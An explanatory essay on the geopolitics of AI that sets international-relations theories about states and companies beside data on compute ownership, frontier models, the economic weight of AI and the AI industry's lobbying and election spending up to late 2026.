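# Private AI companies and states as actors in the geopolitics of AI

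## Why are states treated as the main actors in world politics, and can a company be one?

International relations is the branch of political science that studies how states deal with one another and with other organisations across borders. Most of its theories treat states as the main actors in world politics because states command armies, make law and sign treaties. Artificial intelligence (AI) complicates this view because governments want the most capable systems for their armed forces, intelligence services and economies, but a small number of private companies build and own them. Scholars disagree about whether this makes the companies powers in their own right or only important suppliers.

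The most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time are called frontier AI. A single general-purpose system can write software, analyse documents and plan long tasks. Developers make such a system by training a very large neural network on text and other data, which takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. This computing power is known as "compute". In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Adam Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation. These companies are private in that no government owns them, though anyone can buy shares in Google's parent company. China has its own developers, such as DeepSeek.

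Customers usually use a model over the internet, while the developer keeps the model on servers it controls. The developer can therefore refuse a customer, forbid certain uses or withdraw the model. Some developers, including DeepSeek, instead release "open weights" models, whose files anyone can download and run. A developer that does this gives up most of that control.

### States, sovereignty and anarchy

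The Montevideo Convention, a 1933 treaty, lists four criteria for statehood: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Sovereignty is a state's final legal authority over its territory and people, recognised by other states. Susan Strange's *The Westfailure system* (1999) described an international order in which each state claims exclusive authority and a monopoly of legitimate violence within its borders. A company may hire guards, but what they may do is subject to the law of the state where they work.

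International relations scholars use the word "anarchy" for the absence of any authority above states. If one state breaks a promise to another, there is no world police force to call. Anarchy in this sense is compatible with order, and two neighbours can trade peacefully under it for a century.

Companies, by contrast, are subject to the authority of states. A court can fine a company, a tax office can freeze its accounts and a legislature can change the law that allows it to exist. Foreign investors can sometimes sue a government before an international tribunal, but they do so under treaties that states wrote and can leave.

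### Waltz's case for putting states first

Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist, made the best-known argument for treating states as the main actors in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He granted that states had never been the only actors, but argued that a theory of the whole international system should be built around them.

Waltz borrowed this reasoning from economics. Economists call a market an oligopoly when a few large firms dominate it, however many small firms there are. Waltz similarly defined the structure of international politics by its ordering principle, which is anarchy, and the distribution of capabilities among its largest units, the great powers. Differences in function between the units would also count, but Waltz thought that states all perform much the same tasks, so he left this element out. On his account, the structure depends on the number of great powers,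 and a rich company can be influential without changing that number.

Waltz argued that even companies richer than many countries operate on terms set by states. A government may leave an industry alone for decades and let it develop its own customs, but the government can withdraw that permission. In a crisis, states rewrite the rules. Waltz would have reconsidered only if companies came to rival the great powers, not if they merely outgrew a few small states.

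Waltz also argued from survival, saying that companies die far more often than states do. He asked which would still be around in a hundred years, states including the United States, the Soviet Union, France and Uganda, or companies including Ford, IBM and Shell, and he bet on the states. The Soviet Union broke up twelve years later, while all three companies are still in business. The breakup counts less against Waltz than it might seem to, since Russia took over the Soviet nuclear arsenal and seat on the UN Security Council, but it does suggest that survival is a matter of degree for both states and companies.

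In a 2000 article, Waltz called nuclear weapons the greatest change in states' means in modern history, but argued that they had left the anarchic structure of the international system intact, so states still had to look after themselves. By this reasoning, an invention, however powerful, changes the structure only if it changes who the great powers are. But every nuclear weapon has belonged to a state, so Waltz never had to deal with a capability of that importance in private hands.

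### The case for companies as actors

Eight years before Waltz's book, the American political scientists Nye and Keohane (1971) criticized the habit of studying only states. Their *Transnational Relations and World Politics* collected studies of multinational companies, trade unions, revolutionary movements, foundations and the Catholic Church. All of these conducted what they called transnational relations, meaning dealings across borders that governments' foreign policy organs do not control.

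Nye and Keohane's objection was partly about definitions. If politics means what states do, then only states can be political actors, and no evidence is needed to show it. They proposed a wider definition, under which politics occurs whenever someone deliberately uses resources, including threats and punishments, to make others behave differently than they otherwise would. A "significant actor" in world politics is then any person or organisation that is somewhat autonomous, controls substantial resources and takes part in political relationships across state lines, even if it has no army or territory.

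In 1965 some 85 companies each had annual sales larger than the gross national product of some 57 voting members of the United Nations, but this comparison overstates the companies' size. Sales include the cost of everything a company buys from others, while national product counts only the value added. A firm that buys parts for 90 dollars and sells the finished machine for 100 has sales of 100 but adds only 10. Banks were better evidence of corporate power, because about twenty of them held enough money to defeat the efforts of monetary authorities even in very powerful countries, at least in the short run.

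Nye and Keohane wrote that governments remained the most important players and had a near monopoly of organised force. But they argued that counting who wins confrontations misses much of companies' influence, because a government that expects a damaging fight with a company may change its policy in advance, leaving no fight to record. Waltz's argument that states can always rewrite the rules does not really answer this, since a state may have the power to do something and still decide that the harm to itself would be too great.

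Susan Strange (1996), in *The Retreat of the State*, went a good deal further. She argued that authority had moved from states to markets and to other institutions, and she judged authority by who in fact brings outcomes about. Governments, on this view, can meddle more and more in their citizens' lives while deciding less and less of what matters to them, and all the meddling hides the loss. In the chapter *Politics and production* she traced the change to companies that once produced for one national market and now produced for the world. She was careful to say that these companies were not, in general, secret powers behind the throne. They were political institutions themselves, because of their relations with society at large. A company that chooses where to put a factory also settles who gets work, which town grows and which treasury collects the tax. (Strange had a wider theory of this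 kind of influence, which she called structural power.)

Her thesis is hard to test because "authority" covers so many kinds of control. A government may lose control over where companies build factories but keep complete control over whether a particular company can trade with a particular enemy. *The Retreat of the State* is most persuasive on questions like where factories go, but much of the geopolitics of AI is about whom companies may trade with.

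### Gilpin's reply

Robert Gilpin, a political economist at Princeton, recalled in the preface to *The Political Economy of International Relations* (1987) that he became interested in the subject while preparing for the Harvard seminar of June 1970, where the contributors to Nye and Keohane's volume first presented their papers. In his own contribution, he disagreed with these ideas. He saw little evidence that the multinational company had significantly affected international politics as an independent actor, and argued that such companies reflect the policies of their home governments. He developed the argument in *U.S. Power and the Multinational Corporation* (1975), claiming that multinationals flourish when a dominant state finds their activity useful and keeps the world economy open to them.

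He relied on the history of the British empire and then of American relations with Europe and Japan. After 1945 Washington wanted a strong Western Europe as an ally against the Soviet Union, so it accepted a European common market that put American exports at a disadvantage. American companies got around the tariff by building factories inside the market. Japan kept most American factories out, and Washington tolerated this because it wanted Japan as an ally too. In both cases the companies' opportunities followed from bargains between governments.

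Gilpin did not expect the arrangement to last forever. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing his 1975 book, summarised his worry that investment abroad brings quick profits but moves wealth, and with it power, away from the home country. A company that invests abroad may therefore help weaken the state whose strength it depends on.

An episode in Nye and Keohane's own volume supports him. In the mid-1960s the United States wanted to slow France's nuclear weapons programme, and did so by forbidding IBM's French subsidiary to sell certain computers to the French government. The decision came from Washington, although an observer in Paris might have thought IBM was the formidable power. The staffing of such companies also supports him. In 150 American multinationals of the 1960s, people from outside the United States made up 21 percent of employees but only 1.5 percent of managers.

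Gilpin's argument also has a weakness. When a company and its home state want the same thing, they behave the same way whether the company is obeying, agreeing or leading. Only a disagreement can show which it is, and disagreements are rare in quiet periods. Dependence may also run in both directions. Sydney Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, draws on Strange and later writers to argue that states often have reason to rely on powerful companies instead of restraining them, since the companies add to national strength. Such a state has the legal means to discipline its companies but a motive not to use them.

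### A four-part test

Waltz, Nye and Keohane, Strange and Gilpin disagree less than it first appears about whether companies matter. They differ over what a company must be able to do before it counts as more than a tool or a rich subject. Their arguments yield four questions to put to any company:

1. **Capability.** Does the company control something that states need and cannot easily get elsewhere?
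2. **Independence.** Does the company itself decide who may use that capability, and for what?
3. **Effect.** Do the company's decisions change what states do?
4. **Survival.** Can the company keep both the capability and the freedom to decide, once a state is determined to take them away?

Capability, independence and effect restate Nye and Keohane's definition of a significant actor, and survival comes from Waltz. Gilpin's doubt sharpens the question of independence. Wealth alone is poor evidence of capability, because a state can buy most things from another seller. The best evidence of independence is a refusal that the company's own government did not want. Effect includes the policies a government drops because it foresees trouble, although these are hard to document. Survival depends on what the state would lose as well as on the law, since a state may be able to break a company but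 decline to because doing so would destroy something it needs.

A company can meet some of the four criteria without meeting the others. IBM had the capability in France and its computers mattered to French policy, but the company did not make the decision, so it does not meet the independence criterion. The banks in Nye and Keohane's volume could frustrate a central bank for a while. They might not have been able to do so against a government ready to close its borders to capital, which is presumably why the claim covered only the short run.

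Google shows the opposite pattern. In 2018, as Reis recounts, its employees pressed the company to back out of Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse, so it meets the test of independence. But the department continued with other contractors, so the effect on the state was small. The case also shows that treating a company as a single actor is a simplification, since Google's managers had taken the contract and its engineers got them to drop it.

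AI developers are likely to give mixed results because, as the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect*, states and AI companies hold different kinds of power. States can regulate, coerce and cut off supplies, while a few companies decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Having one kind of power does not automatically bring the other. A government that seized a developer's servers would have the chips and the model files, but it would still depend on the engineers to build the next model, and they could resign.

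The textbook chapter *Transnational Actors and International Organizations in Global Politics* argues against assuming in advance that governments decide everything, because who determines the outcome differs from one issue to the next. The outcome also depends on which state is involved. A company's home state, where it has its headquarters, can usually reach its managers, bank accounts and main laboratories, while a host state, a foreign country where it operates, may be able to reach only a sales office. Segal warns that technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over tax or content rules. The same developer could lose a dispute with Washington within weeks and win one against a small country that has no frontier AI of its own.

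## How much frontier AI capability do companies hold compared with governments?

A company's strength in a dispute with a government depends partly on how much frontier AI capability the government already has. Nobody can measure that capability directly, so researchers count the inputs to frontier AI (chips, electricity, money and skilled people) and the finished models. Companies lead governments on all of these counts, usually by a wide margin. But the counts leave out a good deal, and several of them trace back to one research group, Epoch AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

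### Who owns the chips?

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, searched company announcements, news pages and lists of scientific supercomputers for machines that could train large AI models. They counted only machines with at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time, and found about 500 that started up between 2019 and early 2025. They classed a machine as private if a company owned it and as public if a government or university did. They put machines with mixed owners in a third group, along with private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government.

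By this count, companies' share of total performance rose from under 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent. Governments kept building, but the performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public ones. In 2019 the top machine was Summit, at a US government laboratory in Tennessee. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI and had more than 50 times Summit's performance.

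The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the coverage is uneven. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Governments tend to publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true public-sector share is probably below 15 percent, not counting secret machines.

Epoch AI, where several of Pilz's co-authors work, has since estimated ownership from chip sales instead. *AI Chip Owners* takes the sales that Nvidia and other chip vendors report, then uses company disclosures and analysts' estimates to work out who bought the chips. It converts every chip into "H100-equivalents", a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

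There is no comparable figure for governments, because their chips are counted together with those of smaller buyers. The Chinese total doesn't measure the Chinese government's share either, since it covers chips sold to companies based in China and excludes smuggled ones. But because the five companies hold 71 percent of the world's AI chips, governments can hold at most 29 percent, which is less than half as much. Their actual share is clearly smaller, since the 29 percent includes the smaller buyers' chips.

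Most of the five big owners are not the developers whose models governments want. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of their computing power from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, whether owned or rented. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. The total for all five, including Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI (xAI's name since SpaceX bought it), was about 6.1 million. The margins of error are large, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

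The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, puts the world's total AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The five developers therefore used just over a third of it. Meta and Google use many of their other chips to choose which advertisements and posts their users see, and cloud companies rent chips to many kinds of customers. The ownership figures show that AI compute is overwhelmingly private, but they overstate how much of it goes into frontier AI.

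### The largest private and public machines in megawatts

Electric power is a good basis for comparing individual sites because outsiders can estimate it. Epoch AI does this using satellite images and building permits. If it knows how many chips a site has, it multiplies that number by the power each chip's server draws. Otherwise, it estimates power from the cooling equipment visible from above. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of these estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026).

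In late November 2026, the largest known AI data centre was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI put its IT power (the capacity for computing hardware, excluding cooling) at 1,246 megawatts. The ranking changes quickly. Earlier that month, Epoch AI had put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind an Amazon site that serves Anthropic.

The largest government machine on public record is LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China. It entered the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, at number one in June 2026 and was still first in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). TOP500 (2026) lists its power as 42.2 megawatts.

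Colossus 2's peak power is an estimated 20 times LineShine's, or between 14 and 28 times allowing for Epoch AI's usual margin of error. Colossus 2's hardware can draw up to 1,246 megawatts. The TOP500 figure for LineShine, 42.2 megawatts, is its average draw during a test. Pilz and colleagues found that peak power was about 1.5 times the average on machines for which they had both figures. If the same ratio holds for LineShine, its peak is about 63 megawatts. Dividing 1,246 by 42.2 gives a higher ratio, about 30, because it compares a peak with an average.

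| Machine | Owner or operator | Listed average power (MW) | Estimated peak or capacity (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | – | 1,246 |
| LineShine | National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen | 42.2 | 63 |
| Aurora | US Department of Energy | 38.7 | 58 |
| El Capitan | US Department of Energy | 29.7 | 45 |

Even a ratio of 20 understates the difference for AI work. LineShine has none of the graphics processors that most AI developers use, as the Associated Press' *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest for first time* (2026) notes. It runs entirely on conventional chips, which suit scientific simulations better. The American machine Frontier does have graphics processors, and Pilz and colleagues rate it at about 14,600 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2 is 1,475,000, or about a hundred times as much. (The two ratings rest on different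 number formats, so the ratio is rough.)

The US government plans to catch up somewhat. The Department of Energy is working with Nvidia and Oracle on Solstice, a planned machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* gives Solstice's planned size as 200 megawatts. That would make it several times the size of any government machine in the table, but only about a sixth of the current size of Colossus 2.

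### Models and money

Industry's lead in finished models is wider still. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, companies made 87 by themselves, or 91.6 percent. Academia made one, companies and universities made five together, and two came from other organisations. OpenAI alone produced 19. The list comes from Epoch AI, whose staff select models for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or frequent citation by other researchers. The count gives each selected model equal weight, regardless of its capability.

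The list also has no separate category for governments, although many now pay for models. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tracks government-backed AI projects around the world. About a third of them aim to develop a general-purpose model or adapt an existing one. If a government pays a company to build a model, a count by maker may list it under the company, though the government may have more say over that model than over any other.

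*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), judged it "plausible" that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. OpenAI has an interest in looking this important to governments, so the claim should be checked.

The paper puts US military spending on research, development and testing at about $140 billion in 2025, close to the roughly $143 billion that the Defense Department requested from Congress for that fiscal year. Private investment in American AI companies was about twice as much in 2025, at $285.9 billion, according to Stanford HAI. Other rich democracies spend far less than either amount on military research. Pruet and colleagues note that in 2016 the United States spent $78.1 billion on it, over seven times as much as all other members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries,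 combined. The others therefore spent about $11 billion at most, and even ten times that would be well under half of American private AI investment in 2025. Private investment in American AI companies thus exceeds military research spending by the United States or any other OECD country. The comparison is less certain for China and Russia, which are not in the OECD and whose spending outsiders know much less about.

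It is less clear what a comparison of private AI investment with military research budgets means for AI capability. Military research budgets pay for aircraft, submarines and missiles, and only a small part goes to AI. Private AI investment pays for sales staff and customer service as well as research, and the figure leaves out much of what the largest technology companies spend on their own data centres.

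Public spending on AI gives a closer comparison. Segal puts US government spending on non-defence AI research and development at about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, against more than $109 billion in private investment in 2024. Stanford HAI counts $20.4 billion in federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, and about $3.7 billion in contracts from European governments. Secret programmes would add to the US figure, but they would have to be enormous to close the gap.

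A government may also have a small AI budget by choice. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the original Colossus had about $7 billion worth of hardware, while the most expensive government machines cost about $600 million each. Seven billion dollars is 5 percent of what the Pentagon spends on research in a year, so the US government could have bought a similar machine. It may not be able to afford the leading machine for much longer. If the trends up to 2025 continue, the hardware for the leading machine of 2030 will cost about $200 billion, more than the Pentagon's whole research budget today.

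### Staff, and the models governments cannot see

A government with few chips can still employ people who understand the technology. Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023 to examine frontier models, and by 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. OpenAI alone had thousands of employees by then. These headcounts are a poor measure of relative expertise, because many OpenAI employees sell or support products, while government laboratories and intelligence agencies employ AI specialists who aren't counted in any institute's staff. Testing models can also be done with far fewer people than building them.

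Such institutes can evaluate models independently, at least once the models are public. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro model was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results, from different tests, put it level with American models released only about two months earlier. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* reports both figures from an article by Emanuele Rossi of the Politeia Research Foundation. Without its own testers, the US government would have had to rely on DeepSeek's account or on other outsiders.

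Unreleased models are much harder to judge. After training a model, a developer usually spends months testing it, refining it and making it cheaper to run. During that time, its staff can use the model in their own work, including on the next model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for seven months the company had a much better model than anything the public could use. A developer may also decide never to release a model because it is too expensive to serve or too dangerous to sell.

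A count of published models therefore tends to understate what the companies have. Compute figures give some idea of how much work they don't publish. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training, and the other half to run products for its users. In 2024, most of the research and training compute went to experiments rather than the final training runs that produce a model for release.

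Outsiders can learn less and less even about the models that companies release. Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their largest models. Satellite images can show that a data centre has doubled in size, but not what is running inside it.

Governments rely on developers for information about internal models, and the rules on disclosure have changed several times. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the US government test major new models before release, but the agreements were voluntary, and testing shortly before release comes late in a model's development.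 A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which are useful but don't replace access to the models because the companies write them themselves.

As a more basic step, Pilz and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report how much compute they have. Governments do not reliably know this even for their own countries.

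### Ownership, access and legal authority

The measures so far don't show that companies alone control frontier AI, because they cover only who owns or makes something. A government can control technology it doesn't own. In the 1960s, for example, IBM owned the computers that France wanted, but the US government decided whether France got them.

Governments may, however, own more supercomputers than is publicly known. The TOP500 lists only machines that their owners choose to enter, and Chinese owners stopped entering theirs in 2022, presumably to avoid American sanctions. LineShine's appearance on the list in 2026 shows that absence from it is weak evidence that a machine doesn't exist. The Associated Press calls the five fastest machines the only "publicly verified" ones of their class.

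A secret machine the size of the original Colossus is quite possible. Its 200,000 chips would be little more than 1 percent of the world's total, and some agencies could afford them. Secret systems could hardly change the overall shares, though. To gain ten percentage points, governments would need another 1.7 million H100-equivalents, more than Colossus 2 has, along with the power lines and cooling plant to support them. Even a small secret system could matter a great deal if an agency had a copy of a good model, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one.

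Governments can also use AI computing and models that they do not own. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, defines "public compute" broadly enough to include vouchers that researchers can spend with private cloud companies. The agreement behind Solstice gives US government researchers access to AI computing before the new machines are finished. Segal recounts that the American armed forces were using Anthropic's Claude in operations in Iran in 2026. The US government can therefore use much more AI capability than it owns, because it can buy most of what other customers can buy and sometimes more. But a customer depends on the supplier's terms, and ordinary access does not include models that the supplier keeps for itself.

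The order nearly reverses if the measure is legal authority. Colossus 2 is in Tennessee and subject to American law. About three-quarters of the AI supercomputer performance in Pilz and colleagues' data was in the United States in 2025, and about 15 percent was in China. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require American companies to fill certain government orders before anyone else's. The U.S. government can also block exports, and its limits on chip sales have left Chinese developers with weaker hardware. As Rossi describes, states keep political authority, regulatory power and control of military force, but depend on capabilities that they often neither develop nor own.

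A government with authority over private computing still needs time to put it to use. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring this delay as "Compute Mobilization Latency", the time between a decision to use computing for national purposes and the moment the capacity is ready. A country with enormous private data centres might do worse in a crisis than a rival that has less compute but has already connected it to its armed forces and intelligence agencies. Nobody has published such a figure for any country. It would probably be more useful for judging the balance between companies and governments than another estimate of who owns the chips, since the right to take over a data centre helps little if the work takes a year and the emergency lasts a month.

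Most governments have little AI computing capacity and no authority over data centres abroad. The European Union had about 6 percent as much AI supercomputer capacity as the United States in Pilz and colleagues' data, and European courts have no authority over a data centre in Texas. Many governments are trying to build their own capacity. CNAS found that they announced more AI infrastructure projects in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2024. These projects reduce a country's dependence on American cloud companies, but most of the best chips are American designs. Pilz and colleagues point out that the US government could block exports of these chips if it came to see such a project as a threat to its lead. The United States also depends on other countries, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of these chips in factories that are mostly outside US territory.

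## How do companies gain power over governments?

Companies own most of the world's AI computing power, but governments can tax them, regulate them and limit whom they sell to. So owning a valuable technology doesn't by itself explain why a government would give a company what it wants. Political scientists have proposed several explanations, mostly with manufacturers, banks or internet companies in mind. The experience of AI developers in 2025 and 2026 fits some of these explanations much better than others.

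### Fear of losing investment

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the best-known explanation in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, he argued, private companies largely decide how many people have jobs and how fast the economy grows. Voters blame the government when growth is poor, but it can't order companies to invest, so it has to persuade them, for instance with low taxes or light regulation. Lindblom called this the "privileged position of business". Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, applies the phrase to Elon Musk's dealings with the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a factory.

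According to Lindblom (1982), when a government adopts a policy that hurts profits, companies invest less or move elsewhere, and growth and employment fall. He called this a "punishing recoil", though companies don't have to intend it as punishment, since each is only protecting its own profits. Politicians who foresee the recoil hold back from such policies, as Culpepper and Thelen (2020) explain in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* Companies can therefore shape policy without asking politicians for anything.

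Texas, for example, exempts data centres from its sales tax. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites research that projects a cost to the state of close to $3.3 billion. Lindblom's theory predicts concessions of this kind. But companies also lobby for tax breaks, so the exemption doesn't show that Texan officials acted without being asked.

### How much of US growth comes from AI?

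Acting against AI companies would hurt the US government badly if American growth depended on their investment. Estimates of AI's contribution to growth in 2025 vary widely. Gizmodo reports that the Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92 percent of growth in the first half of the year to investment in information processing equipment and software. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 39 percent of third-quarter growth to AI. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said AI investment had added "basically zero" over the year.

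They covered different periods, but much of the disagreement is about imports. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. If an American company spends $1 million on servers made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 million, and the purchase adds nothing to American GDP.

Federal Reserve economists calculated that AI spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 percent US growth in the first quarter of 2026, or about a third. Harici, a Turkish news site, notes that the figure would have been much higher without the imports. In the third quarter, investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent, according to Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*. The government later raised its estimate of that quarter's growth to 4.3 percent. *Импорт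 оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, cites analysts who think imports of AI equipment reduced the growth rate by about 1.5 points. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as the related imports subtracted.

If AI companies cut their spending, imports would fall too, so the immediate loss of GDP would be much smaller than the drop in investment. A fall in the stock market could make the loss worse. The economist Dean Baker argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) that gains in share prices are driving consumer spending, which would leave the economy vulnerable if AI shares collapsed. But he also thinks that AI is drawing construction workers and other resources away from other kinds of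 building, some of which might recover if the boom ended.

But Lindblom's mechanism depends on what politicians expect, so a senator who has heard the 92 percent figure may be cautious even if the figure is wrong.

The political scientist David Vogel objected in 1987 that business often fails to get what it wants. Later scholars replied that companies and governments depend on each other, to a degree that varies between countries, periods and companies. This view is more realistic but harder to refute, because it is consistent with both a company's victories and its defeats. The best evidence against Lindblom would be governments that knowingly gave up investment without losing voters' support.

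On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and backed restrictions or bans in all but one, as Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Five Ohio communities approved outright bans, and four more banned data centres that use over 25 megawatts. These voters were giving up construction work and property tax revenue. But a finished data centre employs few people, and a town that rejects one has almost no effect on national growth. A president considering a nationwide halt to data centre construction would have much more to lose.

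### Strange's four structures

Susan Strange, in *States and Markets* (1988), thought that governments depend on more than investment. She distinguished relational power, the ability to make someone do something, from structural power, the ability to shape the conditions under which others choose. She found structural power in four areas: security, production, finance and knowledge.

Power in the security structure belongs to whoever can protect people from violence. AI developers sell software to armed forces but don't command any, so states still have far more of this power. The production structure determines what gets made, by whom and how. AI developers have some power over it because other companies build products on their models and have to adapt when a developer raises prices or withdraws a model.

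The finance structure determines who can get credit and on what terms. AI developers mostly depend on investors for money, but their spending may affect what everyone else pays to borrow. Baker describes a widely held view that AI accounts for most of the rise of about one percentage point in the interest rate on ten-year US government debt over the past year, though he isn't sure he agrees. If this view is right, companies that build data centres have unintentionally raised the government's borrowing costs.

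Developers' strongest position is in the knowledge structure, which covers who discovers things and who may learn of them. Legislators who want to regulate AI need information about unreleased models, and they need to know which tests are feasible and what they would cost. Many of the people with this knowledge work for the companies, so a developer can weaken a rule just by advising that a stricter one would be impractical. It would count against this explanation if government testers regularly found such advice to be wrong and lawmakers overruled it. The British and American testing institutes could check the advice, at least for the models they can examine.

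A weakness of Strange's framework is that a scholar who looks for power in four places will usually find some. It helps to ask how easily a customer could replace the company. A government that could switch from Anthropic to Google within a month depends on the AI industry but not much on Anthropic.

A company's structural power can also serve its home state. Reis draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who study how states use private networks against each other. Much of the world's internet traffic passes through American companies, which lets the US government monitor other countries' communications. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that American and British agencies had been collecting data from the servers of Microsoft, Google, Apple and others. Farrell and Newman also describe "chokepoints", where a state uses its authority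 over a company to cut a rival off from something it needs. If foreign governments depended on an American AI developer, Washington could use that dependence to monitor them or to cut them off.

### Lobbying and election spending

The political scientist Doris Fuchs divided business power into three kinds in *Business Power in Global Governance* (2007). Structural power comes from others' dependence on a business. Instrumental power comes from direct efforts to influence officials, such as lobbying, donations and hiring people out of government. Discursive power is the ability to shape how people understand an issue, including which policies they consider reasonable.

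Instrumental power is the easiest to observe because much of the spending behind it is public. AI developers, their executives and their investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the November 2026 congressional elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

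The industry was divided over regulation. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Its big donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts AI super PACs' total spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

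They spent most heavily on the June primary for a Manhattan congressional seat. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, while Public First supported him. Counts of their combined spending range from about $21 million to $27 million. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and wanted AI regulation. In his victory speech, Lasher promised not to take cues from either AI company (Fortune, 2026).

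In November the industry also lost the competitive race on which it had spent the most. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Molly White, a writer who tracks political spending by technology companies, counted AI and cryptocurrency groups together in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) and found them on the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. Most of the groups' money came from cryptocurrency companies, so the count is weak evidence about AI spending.

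High win rates can also mislead, as White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't*. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, reported that it had backed the winner in about 92 percent of its races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A donation to a candidate who would win anyway may still buy goodwill, but election results don't measure that.

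Legislation is a better measure of what companies gain. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which would have given companies much of what Leading the Future later asked for. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Leading the Future launched the month after the Senate vote, and Congress has still not passed a law overriding state AI rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He may have underestimated its effect, because a legislator who watched the campaign against Bores might quietly decide not to sponsor an AI bill. If legislators targeted by the industry kept sponsoring such bills and held their seats, that would be good evidence that its money has little effect.

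### Rivalry with China as an argument against regulation

The clearest example of discursive power in AI is the argument that regulation would let China win. In a 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Supporters of the ten-year ban on state AI laws said the United States would lose the AI race without it. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

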